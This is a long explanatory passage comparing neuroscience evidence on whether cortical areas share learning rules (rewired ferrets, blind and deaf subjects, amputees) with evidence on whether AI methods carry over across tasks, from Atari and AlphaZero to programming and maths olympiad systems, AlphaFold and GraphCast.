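Single neurons in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as those in V1. As in V1, the sideways connections tended to link patches that responded most strongly to similar angles. But the map of angles was coarser and less regular than V1's, and Sur told MIT News that the rewired auditory cortex had "less graceful organization". In 1992, Roe, Pallas and colleagues had also found that cells in the rewired cortex responded to larger parts of the visual field than cells in V1 do.

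The surgeons had changed only what reached the thalamus, so the visual signals must have reshaped the connections within A1. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that rewiring also altered the connections between the two hemispheres. The simplest explanation is that A1 and V1 have similar learning rules, which produce similar circuits when they receive similar signals.

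The remaining differences between the maps could mean that A1 was already partly committed to sound. They could also come from slightly different input, since most of the retinal fibres that reached the rewired cortex came from a different class of cell than those that supply V1.

### Seeing with the rewired cortex

The ferrets might have a map of angles but be unable to use it, or the signals might seem like sounds to them. Sur's group therefore rewired only one hemisphere in another set of ferrets. These ferrets learned to go to one side when they saw a light with the normal hemisphere and to the other side when they heard a sound. Then the researchers showed a light to the rewired hemisphere. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets would have gone to the side for sounds if the light had seemed like a sound. They went to the side for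 lights.

*Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a critical review of such research by the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, describes the next steps. The researchers first destroyed the normal visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side, and the ferrets could still detect lights there. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired primary auditory cortex (A1), the ferrets largely lost this ability, so the rewired cortex had been doing something they needed in order to see. They still responded to sound, probably because the other hemisphere's auditory cortex was intact.

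Makin and Krakauer point out that the ferrets only had to notice a light, not recognise a shape or use the new map of angles, so the test does not show whether the map contributed anything to their vision. Sur's group did find that rewired ferrets could do more than detect a light. They could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though with less acuity than through the normal pathway, and this is a much simpler task than recognising objects.

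### How far the ferret results extend

Marcus and colleagues raise further objections to treating the ferrets as proof that the cortex is uniform. A1 and V1 are both primary sensory areas, so they may share a way of recognising patterns that areas for planning or language lack. The rewired A1 also kept some of its own properties. Finally, the surgeons relied on growing fibres to connect the eye to the cortex, and these fibres were guided partly by molecular signals that visual and auditory areas share. The same method might not work for an area with different signals.

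Other experiments have extended the result to touch. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how Douglas Frost, working with hamsters, and Sur, working with ferrets, developed the technique. By cutting the fibres that carry touch signals instead of those that carry sound, experimenters could lead retinal fibres into the part of the thalamus that deals with touch. But this part, like the one that deals with sound, supplies a primary sensory area.

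A more demanding test would send visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which differs more from V1 in its cells and connections. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues knew of no published report that anyone had done this successfully. They took the lack of reports as indirect evidence that areas are not generally interchangeable. This evidence is weak because the experiment may be technically difficult and failed attempts often go unpublished. In 2023, Makin and Krakauer still called it an open question whether rerouting to the prefrontal cortex would give the same result.

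### The visual cortex of people born blind

Makin and Krakauer review studies of people blind from birth whose visual cortex became active while they read Braille, listened to complex sounds or did tasks involving language, numbers or memory. But a brain scan can show activity in an area that contributes nothing to the task. To check whether an area contributes, researchers can hold a magnetic coil against the scalp. Its pulses induce small electric currents that briefly disrupt the tissue underneath.

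In one such experiment, pulses to the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made when reading Braille, compared with pulses into the air. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this result because pulses to the brain's touch and movement area for the reading hand had a smaller effect. If the visual cortex merely helped to process touch, it should not matter more than the area that normally processes touch. In a later study, pulses over V1 disrupted blind people's ability to work with the meanings of words, so the Braille errors may have had more to do with language than with touch. Makin and Krakauer add that repeated pulses also affect tissue beyond the target, so they cannot show exactly which area was responsible.

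King (2015), in *Crossmodal plasticity and hearing capabilities following blindness*, reports that magnetic pulses over a visual area in the right hemisphere made blind people worse at locating sounds. The pulses did not affect their judgements of pitch or loudness, or sighted people's performance on any of the tasks. The visual regions that blind people use to locate sounds also help sighted people locate what they see, so these regions do the same kind of work in both groups but with a different sense.

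Everyone has some of the connections that make this possible. After sighted adults wore a blindfold for five days, their visual cortex began to respond to touch. King thinks such rapid changes probably reveal connections that were already there. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that sighted primates have direct connections from auditory areas to early visual areas.

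The route that Sur's group created in ferrets is less likely to explain what happens in blind people. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* points out that animals whose visual thalamus took on another sense had lost the pathway from the eye before it matured. This pathway is much more developed in newborn humans. A brain-scanning study of people born blind found plenty of non-visual activity in the visual cortex but reported none in the visual thalamus. The non-visual signals may therefore reach the visual cortex from other parts of the cortex.

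King also notes that blind people often locate sounds to the left or right more accurately than sighted people, but tend to be worse at judging how high up a sound comes from. Sight normally helps to calibrate hearing during childhood, and extra cortex does not fully replace that help.

### Bedny's pluripotent cortex

The neuroscientist Marina Bedny draws a much stronger conclusion from studies of blind people. She argues that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning "capable of assuming a broad range of unrelated cognitive functions". The term comes from stem-cell biology. She relies especially on language and arithmetic, because understanding a sentence seems to have little in common with detecting edges. If the same tissue can do either, the signals it receives during development must largely determine its function.

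King mentions a study that fits her account. It found that people who have been blind from an early age have weaker links between visual and auditory cortex, but stronger links between visual cortex and the frontal and parietal areas involved in thinking. Those areas might be giving the visual cortex a new function, but King suggests that they could instead be directing attention more strongly. Attention could make the visual cortex active during a language task even if the visual cortex did not process the sentence.

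The word-meaning experiment supports Bedny more than the Braille experiment does, because it suggests that the visual cortex contributes to language. Makin and Krakauer consider the overall evidence for such high-level work in V1 indecisive because the tasks leave too many alternative explanations. They also report that most of the non-visual activity in blind people is in visual areas beyond V1, some of which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people.

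### Makin and Krakauer's case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer accept that experience changes the brain, but they deny that it gives a cortical area a fundamentally new function. They set three criteria for "reorganisation":

- The area receives a new input or, in the motor cortex, produces a new output.
- It carries out a new computation that the same area does not perform in a typical brain.
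- The new input and computation matter for behaviour.

They argue that none of the famous examples meets all three. In their view, an area that seems to change function is making more use of an ability it already had, which may have been too weak for earlier researchers to detect.

Part of their argument is about how researchers draw brain maps. Suppose a neuron responds with a strength of 6 to the left eye and 4 to the right. On a map that shows only the stronger response, the neuron belongs to the left eye. If the left eye is covered from birth and the neuron stops responding to it, the neuron belongs to the right eye on the map. The right eye then seems to have taken over, even though the neuron's response to it is still 4. This matters for a classic experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Almost all the neurons they tested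 in the visual cortex then responded only to the open eye, but most would have responded to that eye anyway.

A study of mice traced the process in more detail. In the mouse's touch cortex, each whisker has its own small patch of neurons, but some neurons in neighbouring patches also respond to it. After a stroke destroyed the patch for one whisker, the number of neighbouring neurons that responded to that whisker did not rise above its original level. Those that had already responded to it before the stroke came to respond more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked the mouse's other whiskers, forcing it to rely on the one that remained.

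Recovery of language after early brain damage shows how limited the brain's ability to replace a damaged area can be. Some children who have a stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth develop normal language, with most of the language activity in the matching areas on the right. Makin and Krakauer point out that these areas also take part in language in healthy people. If any healthy cortex could take over language, we would expect such children to recover more often and in more varied ways. But most babies who have a stroke around birth grow up with lasting disabilities.

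Makin and Krakauer explain the evidence from blindness in the same way. One visual area responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people and to body shapes felt by touch in blind people. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch use an area that normally recognises written words. When blind people hear sounds made by different kinds of objects, one part of their visual cortex groups the objects much as it does in sighted people looking at pictures. Activity in this region also carries some information about the sounds when sighted people hear them, though the signal is weaker.

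Experiments on deaf cats test this explanation more directly because researchers can switch off a small area of the cortex by cooling it. When they cooled an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds, cats deafened early in life almost lost the ability to locate things they saw on the opposite side, but hearing cats did not. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision, and cooling an area of the visual cortex impaired vision in both groups. A higher auditory area had taken on visual work in the deaf cats, but that work was still locating things, and the cats still needed their visual cortex.

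The rewired ferrets used A1 for vision and the deaf cats did not, although A1 lacked sound input in both. This is probably because the ferrets' A1 received strong signals directly from the eyes. In ordinary deafness, the fibres from the eyes still go to their usual destination, so the cats do not show what A1 could learn if it received those signals.

Makin and Krakauer also cite children born with dense cataracts who could see some things immediately after surgery, even at the age of 12. The children were also fooled by the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Neither should have happened if the visual cortex had been given over entirely to other work. But the children may have received some light through the cataracts, and a cortical area could take on additional work without losing all its ability to process visual input.

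A general difficulty with the case against reorganisation is that latent ability is easy to propose after the fact. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* describes a search for visual inputs to single auditory neurons in ordinary ferrets, and such inputs would count as a sign of latent ability. But a weak response to light does not show that an area can already do what V1 does. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to specify what an area can do in typical brains, then predict which new jobs it could and could not take on.

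### Before and after an amputation

Much of the dispute about adults concerns amputation. The primary touch cortex contains a map of the body in which the hand lies next to the face. Earlier studies in monkeys and people suggested that, after an amputation, the face or lips take over the hand's part of the map. Most of the human studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show how any one person's map had changed.

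In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin (the senior author) and colleagues scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation, and again three and six months afterwards. One was scanned again after a year and a half, and another after five years. The comparison group was 16 people with both arms, each scanned four times over six months.

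In the scanner, the participants tapped each finger, pursed their lips and moved their toes. After the amputation, they tried to move the fingers of their phantom hand, which all three could still feel. These attempts activated the cortex in a way that imagining the movement did not, and muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted.

For each finger, the researchers compared the pattern of activity before the operation with the pattern six months after it. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.91, within the normal range for the comparison group. The researchers also used the scans from before the amputation to train a program to tell the fingers apart, then tested it on the phantom fingers. It was right about 90% of the time for the person scanned after a year and a half, 67% for the person scanned after five years and 89% for the third person after six months. All three were clearly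 above chance. The person with the lowest score had difficulty moving the hand before losing it.

The cortex's lip region did not expand into the hand region in any of the three amputees. Lip activity in the hand region was also no higher in 26 other amputees, who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, so it does not seem to increase over longer periods.

This is strong evidence against a large takeover by the lips in these three adults, though it does not rule out smaller changes. In two of them, activity distinguished the fingers less clearly at the last scan than before the operation. Schone and colleagues think the longer gap between scans could explain this, but the comparison group was followed for only six months. They also report that other studies have found remapping in children and some researchers think a preserved hand map and reorganisation can coexist.

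*Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance*, a study of two people with phantom pain, favours the older view. Both had enlarged motor maps for the remaining part of the limb, and these maps became more balanced as the pain decreased after magnetic stimulation. The study measured the size of the motor maps but did not test whether the map of the missing hand remained, so its results are compatible with those of Schone and colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot decide between the two accounts.

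The stable hand maps are weak evidence on whether the cortex has a general learning rule, because even an artificial neural network trained by a general procedure keeps what it has learned if nothing changes its weights. Schone and colleagues suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as commands to move, help maintain the hand map. The area may therefore have lost less of its input than the earlier theory assumed.

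### What latent ability concedes

If Makin and Krakauer are right, a cortical area can take on a new function only if it could already do something similar. This would count against Bedny's claim that newborn cortex can take on unrelated functions. But Makin and Krakauer's explanation also requires different areas to share some computations, since otherwise a deaf cat's auditory cortex could not help the cat locate what it sees.

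Sur's group had suggested the same thing about the ferrets. Makin and Krakauer quote the group's conclusion that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Makin and Krakauer agree that V1 and A1 share a basic circuit, much like the canonical microcircuit, and that this could explain why A1 can handle visual signals. They reject the idea that A1 became a different kind of area, but they accept a limited version of Mountcastle's hypothesis for the primary sensory cortex.

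They also give little weight to the ferrets' map of angles, because nobody showed that the animals used it. That is reasonable for judging whether A1 gained a new function in behaviour. For a shared learning rule, it matters more that A1 neurons became selective for angles at all. A1's connections changed along with the signals, so it did more than apply a finished circuit to a new input.

None of this shows that the prefrontal cortex learns in the same way. If visual signals produced a similar map there, Marcus would find it much harder to argue that frontal areas have fundamentally different circuits. If no such map appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the fibres might not have formed working connections.

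## Whether one AI method carries over to many tasks

Neuroscientists have to infer from a ferret's cortex that two areas may learn in similar ways. AI developers know exactly which learning procedure they used, so they can apply it to a new task and see whether it works. When they report that a method works on many tasks, they can mean any of three things:

- A shared recipe. Developers use the same basic design and learning procedure for every task, but they adjust the settings and train a new network each time.
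- A shared configuration. They also keep the settings the same, so nobody has to retune anything. Each task still gets its own network.
- A shared model. One trained network, with one set of weights, does all the tasks.

A shared model is the most demanding of these, but any of them can cover a narrow range of tasks or a broad one.

### From Atari games to Gato

The Atari system that Karnofsky cited in 2016 had a shared configuration within a narrow range. Researchers at DeepMind tested it on 49 games with the same design and settings, and trained a new network for each game on about 38 days' worth of play. From the images on the screen, the network estimated the value, Q, of each possible action. The learning procedure then moved each estimate towards

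target = r + γ · (highest Q in the next situation),

where r is the reward just received and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If an action earns 1 point and leads to a situation whose best action is worth 10, the target is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. The system reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the games. The researchers had chosen the settings by experimenting with only five games, so the settings carried over to the other 44. But the system scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player needs a long series of correct actions to earn the first points.

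AlphaZero used one method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, a search uses these suggestions to look ahead, and the network then learns from the results. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and supplied the rules, but changed hardly any settings. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists later systems of the same family that optimised quantum dynamics and found more efficient algorithms for sorting and for multiplying matrices. Researchers first had to turn each of these problems into a kind of game, with legal moves and a score.

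The transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, spread further still. In 2020, another Google group cut photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels became a sequence of 196 patches. With about a million training images, the network did worse than good convolutional networks, but with about 300 million it matched or beat them. More data made up for its lack of the built-in assumptions about images that convolutional networks have, as Sutton would expect. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) uses a transformer to transcribe speech. Protein researchers treat the 20 amino acids as an alphabet and train transformers to fill in missing letters. All these developers reused the design, but they had to choose new data, a new training target and a new way to turn the data into tokens.

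DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system, uses one configuration for a much wider range of tasks than the Atari system did. Danijar Hafner and his colleagues released it in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025, with results on more than 150 tasks. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), which builds on this work, DreamerV3 learns a world model that predicts the next situation, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Two other networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward, then learn entirely from sequences that the world model generates.

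Developers usually have to retune such systems because rewards differ in size from task to task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the first version of Hafner's paper, lists several techniques that make this unnecessary. One compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1).

DreamerV3 compresses large rewards, so that a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, and the same settings can suit both. Those settings also worked for images and for readings from a robot's joints, and in two-dimensional and three-dimensional worlds. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human examples. However, the researchers built some knowledge of how to succeed into the rewards by giving one at each of 12 milestones, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

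DeepMind's Gato was an early attempt to use one model for very different tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how one network learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato turns all its data into tokens. For example, it divides the range of a motor command, from −1 to 1, into 1,024 steps, so a command of 0.5 becomes step 768. A transformer then predicts the next token, and the context determines whether that token is a word, a button press or a joint movement.

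Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of its tasks. But it had learned most of the games and control tasks by imitating other AI systems, which researchers had trained on each task separately. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated spaces, observed that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one network for all its tasks.

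A later project adapted a model already trained on text and images to robot control, navigation, video games and computer interfaces. According to *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), the adapted model outperformed or closely matched specialist systems. In one simulated task, it had to go and pick up objects in unfamiliar rooms. It succeeded 83% of the time, more often than a system trained with access to the simulator's exact state.

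### The programming contest between o1-ioi and o3

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared a specialised system with a later general model on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. The 2024 contest had two five-hour sessions and six problems, each worth up to 100 points. Contestants can earn some of a problem's points by solving easier subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

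The specialised system, o1-ioi, began as o1, a general "reasoning model". This is a language model that has learned by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI gave it further training on programming problems and a strategy that people had designed for the contest:

1. Divide each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs for each subtask, along with programs that check if the inputs are valid.
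3. Run the 10,000 programs on these inputs and group together those that give identical outputs. Correct programs always agree, while incorrect ones often fail in different ways.
4. Score each group with a learned estimate of quality, and subtract points for failed tests.
5. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

o1-ioi took part in the 2024 contest under the same time limit as the students and scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. If OpenAI had submitted 50 programs at random, the average score would have been 156, so the strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had written many correct programs that its strategy failed to pick out.

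The general model, o3, had much more reinforcement learning and no strategy designed for the IOI. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 spent the most computation. They scored 395.64 on the same problems. During training, o3 learned to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs, which was also part of the hand-built strategy.

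OpenAI also simulated contests on the website Codeforces, which gives each competitor a rating:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a language model without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

In rating systems of this kind, the chance that the stronger competitor finishes ahead is

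1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in rating. Between o3 and the full o1-ioi system, d is 510, which gives o3 about a 95% chance.

The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI tested o3 on the IOI problems after the contest, using a version trained on more recent data, although it checked that the data did not include the problems. More importantly, OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation and did not train a specialist with the same amount, so the result can't show that general training is better for a given amount of computation. It does show that, within about a year, a general model could do without the strategy. The strategy was still useful to o1-ioi, raising its rating by 407 points.

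OpenAI did not train a model for the next IOI, in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that the company entered a group of general reasoning models and came sixth in a ranking with 330 human contestants. The best model was the one that had recently reached gold-medal level in mathematics. The Decoder adds that OpenAI still used a simple procedure to select answers. A month later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said the company had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC and had let the system itself choose which answers to submit.

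### Specialised programming systems since o3

Specialised strategies remained useful for weaker models. A team at Nvidia used one to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes the strategy, which groups and ranks large numbers of programs much as o1-ioi's did.

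Some of the same researchers then built a specialised system that outscored every human contestant at the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a general Nvidia model of 550 billion parameters on worked solutions to programming problems and combined it with a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, GenCorrect normally generates 200 programs per problem, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their scores to guide the next round. The system scored 535.4 of 600 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human. It kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it ran on up to 760 graphics processors and the IOI did not supervise the attempt.

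The specialised model relied on a general language model, GLM-5.2, for its worked solutions. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% on the 2025 problems with a single attempt, while the specialised model scored 59.4%. For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues accepted a drop to 52.8% in return for generating text 3.7 times as fast, because GenCorrect benefits from more attempts. They also made GenCorrect's final round much larger. In five later runs with the standard procedure, the system averaged 521.7 points, with a range from 495.0 to 545.8, so the changes for the contest may have made little difference. Nobody entered GLM-5.2 with GenCorrect for comparison, so it is unclear whether the task needed a specialised model.

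Specialisation more clearly helped a small model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. Training on programming raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 130 to 291 points. The large Nvidia model, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time, scored 273 before any specialised training. This supports Drexler's argument that a system optimised for one task can do it with fewer resources.

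### AlphaProof and the language models

In mathematics, the specialised system was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It builds a proof out of tactics, small commands that change what remains to be proved. A transformer with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search algorithm based on AlphaZero's tries out the suggested tactics.

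AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so training pushes it toward short proofs. When a proof splits into several parts, only the longest part counts toward the value. If the parts need 3 and 5 more tactics, the value is −5 rather than −8.

A program can practise a board game by playing repeatedly from the same starting position, but AlphaProof needed many different problems, and few existed in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore adapted Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean problems. Even a wrong translation was useful, because it still gave AlphaProof a statement to prove or disprove. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. When a problem is especially hard, AlphaProof also generates variations of it and trains on them before trying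 again, which can take hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports AlphaProof's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a rule-based geometry program, solved a fourth. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

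A year later, language models did better while writing their proofs in ordinary language:

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, using the IMO's rules |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 | Former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | The IMO |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | 30 | The IMO |
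| 2026 | Systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 | The IMO |
| 2026 | Four other leading models, in an investor's own test | 42 | AI agents |

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that OpenAI hired its own graders for its 2025 result, while Google DeepMind obtained official certification. The results for Huawei and Xiaohongshu come from The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), which also reports that seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks.

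The language models of 2025 worked under stricter rules than AlphaProof had in 2024, when people translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof had up to three days for each one. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), said that his company's model kept to those sessions and used no tools or internet. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think Achieves Gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that Gemini also worked within the time limit and explored several lines of reasoning at the same time.

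Wei said that OpenAI had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology". The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* gives this some support. It reports that the same reinforcement-learning system helped train both ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest.

A score of 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) does not necessarily show more ability than 28 in 2024, because the problems were different. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that five of the 2025 problems were easy to medium by IMO standards and required only abilities that earlier models had already shown. Neither OpenAI's model nor Gemini solved the one hard problem, while AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem in 2024. The gold-medal systems were also ahead of publicly available models.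 *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new contest problems, found that the models it evaluated scored below 40% on the 2025 exam.

By 2026 the difficulty of the problems was a weaker objection, since official graders had given two systems full marks. It is unclear how much of either system was built for mathematics. The four other perfect scores are less reliable. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, graded them.

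Nvidia's entry shows how such grading can go wrong. Nvidia trained Nemotron for olympiad mathematics and used AI models to judge its proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that these models accepted Nemotron's answers to two problems, but the official graders gave each answer only one point. Full credit would have added 12 points. A separate group of AI graders made the same mistake, so the models seem to miss the same kinds of errors.

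A proof checker like Lean's avoids this weakness if the formal statement matches the original problem. General models and formal checkers can also work together. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls these problems low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test.

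AlphaProof also has much in common with the general models. It uses a transformer, pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and reinforcement learning. The language models replaced its formal environment and search but kept most of these general methods. The comparison was therefore mostly between shared methods that researchers had adapted to one field and a shared model that could already do many other things.

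### Proteins and the weather

Researchers have had more reason to build specialised systems where the important data are not text or code. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments can determine them. It uses attention, as a transformer does, but its designers also built in a good deal of biology and geometry:

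- The network receives the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so changes that occur together suggest which parts of the chain are close.
- It keeps a record of every pair of amino acids and updates these records in triangles. This helps it make the distances consistent. For instance, if A is 5 units from B and B is 4 units from C, then A can't be more than 9 units from C.

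AlphaFold 2 also learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over several decades, work that more computing power could not have replaced.

Its successor, AlphaFold 3 (2024), moved partly towards a general design. It predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and generates the atoms' positions with a diffusion model, the method behind many image generators. The diffusion model is simpler than the part of AlphaFold 2 it replaced, which was designed specifically for protein chains, but the designers kept the triangles. AlphaFold's history therefore only partly supports Sutton's lesson.

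Weather forecasting is similar. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) takes two descriptions of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts its state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, reaching a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. GraphCast was more accurate than a leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures tested. It has only about 37 million parameters, and its designers arranged the network as a mesh around the globe. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly using its own machine-learning system in 2025.

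GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from four decades of records, without its designers programming the equations of physics into the network. However, a conventional weather model, which does use those equations, had helped produce the records by filling gaps in the observations from weather stations and satellites. GraphCast was an impressive success for learning over hand-written equations, but it relied on decades of specialised work.

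Both cases fit Goldfeder and colleagues' view that a general method can produce specialised systems. They count against the stronger idea that one trained model will soon do everything best. A language model can run AlphaFold or read a weather forecast, which makes the combined system more general, but this does not teach the language model to predict how proteins fold or to simulate the atmosphere.

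### What is task-specific in a general model

Even a general language model depends on a lot of work on particular tasks, much of it on the data. Google DeepMind's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) credits two people with leading the work on training data and expert evaluation for the IMO system, and four others with leading the model's training. Gemini could do many kinds of tasks, but people had still prepared it for the contest.

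Reinforcement learning also needs environments, each consisting of a problem and a way to check the answer. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 programming problems and packaged them with time limits, tests and example solutions. They rejected an environment if a known correct solution failed or an incorrect one passed. Only 3,219 problems had tests reliable and fast enough for reinforcement learning.

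The problems also have to be of suitable difficulty. Ficek and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the learning procedure compared the successful attempts with the failures. It learned nothing if all 16 had the same result. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

At p = 50%, this is almost certain. At p = 1%, the chance is about 15%, and at p = 0.1%, it is less than 2%. Someone therefore has to find problems that the model can already solve occasionally, or give it worked solutions first. In Nvidia's experiments, reinforcement learning alone raised the small model's score from 21.7% to 24.9%. Training on a stronger model's solutions raised it to 46.7%.

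These environments are easiest to build when a computer can check the answer, as in programming. Long proofs are harder to grade. The mathematician Terence Tao said of the proofs a model would produce in training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI apparently found a more general way to train its IMO model, but Nvidia's experience shows that AI graders are still imperfect. Legal advice or a business strategy would be even harder to grade.

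Developers also add tools and a harness, the software that controls when a model plans, checks its work or tries again. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models' attempts at the 2026 IMO with different harnesses. GLM-5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, with no change to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest with either harness. AI models audited the proofs, though three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

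AutoFyn used the same harness for all the models, so a harness can be general too. GLM-5.2 gained a lot from it and Claude Fable 5 did not, which resembles what happened in programming, where o3 no longer needed the strategy designed for o1-ioi. The strongest models may depend less on such help because they have learned to plan and check for themselves. But the contest had a maximum score, so we can't tell from it whether Claude Fable 5 would have benefited on harder problems.

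People don't have to do all the preparation. Nvidia used an automated system to find and package its programming problems, and AlphaProof's problems came from a language model. If AI can prepare the data and environments for a new task, a general method can spread widely even though each task still needs its own preparation. Drexler had expected AI development to work like this, but he thought it would lead to many specialised services rather than one model with many abilities.

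### How many breakthroughs since 2016?

Whether Karnofsky's guess of one to three further breakthroughs was right depends on what counts as a breakthrough.

| What counts | Candidates since 2016 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A new foundation for AI, as important as deep learning | None | 0 |
| A general method behind large gains in many fields | The transformer, large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning for reasoning | 3 |
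| Any influential new technique | Those three, AlphaZero's self-play, learning from human preferences, diffusion models, step-by-step prompting | At least 7 |

Every method in the table builds on deep learning, so on the strictest reading, deep learning has needed no further breakthrough so far. Thousands of smaller improvements also went into each system, and a critic could keep adding them to the last row almost indefinitely. Hanson would consider them an essential part of the progress.

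The middle row seems closest to what Karnofsky meant, but even there the count is uncertain. Researchers had used attention in translation since 2014, and Karnofsky mentioned attention models as recent progress. The transformer could count as an extension of that existing work, which would reduce the count to two. Pretraining and reinforcement learning also have long histories, so arguably developers mainly discovered how well old ideas work on a large scale.

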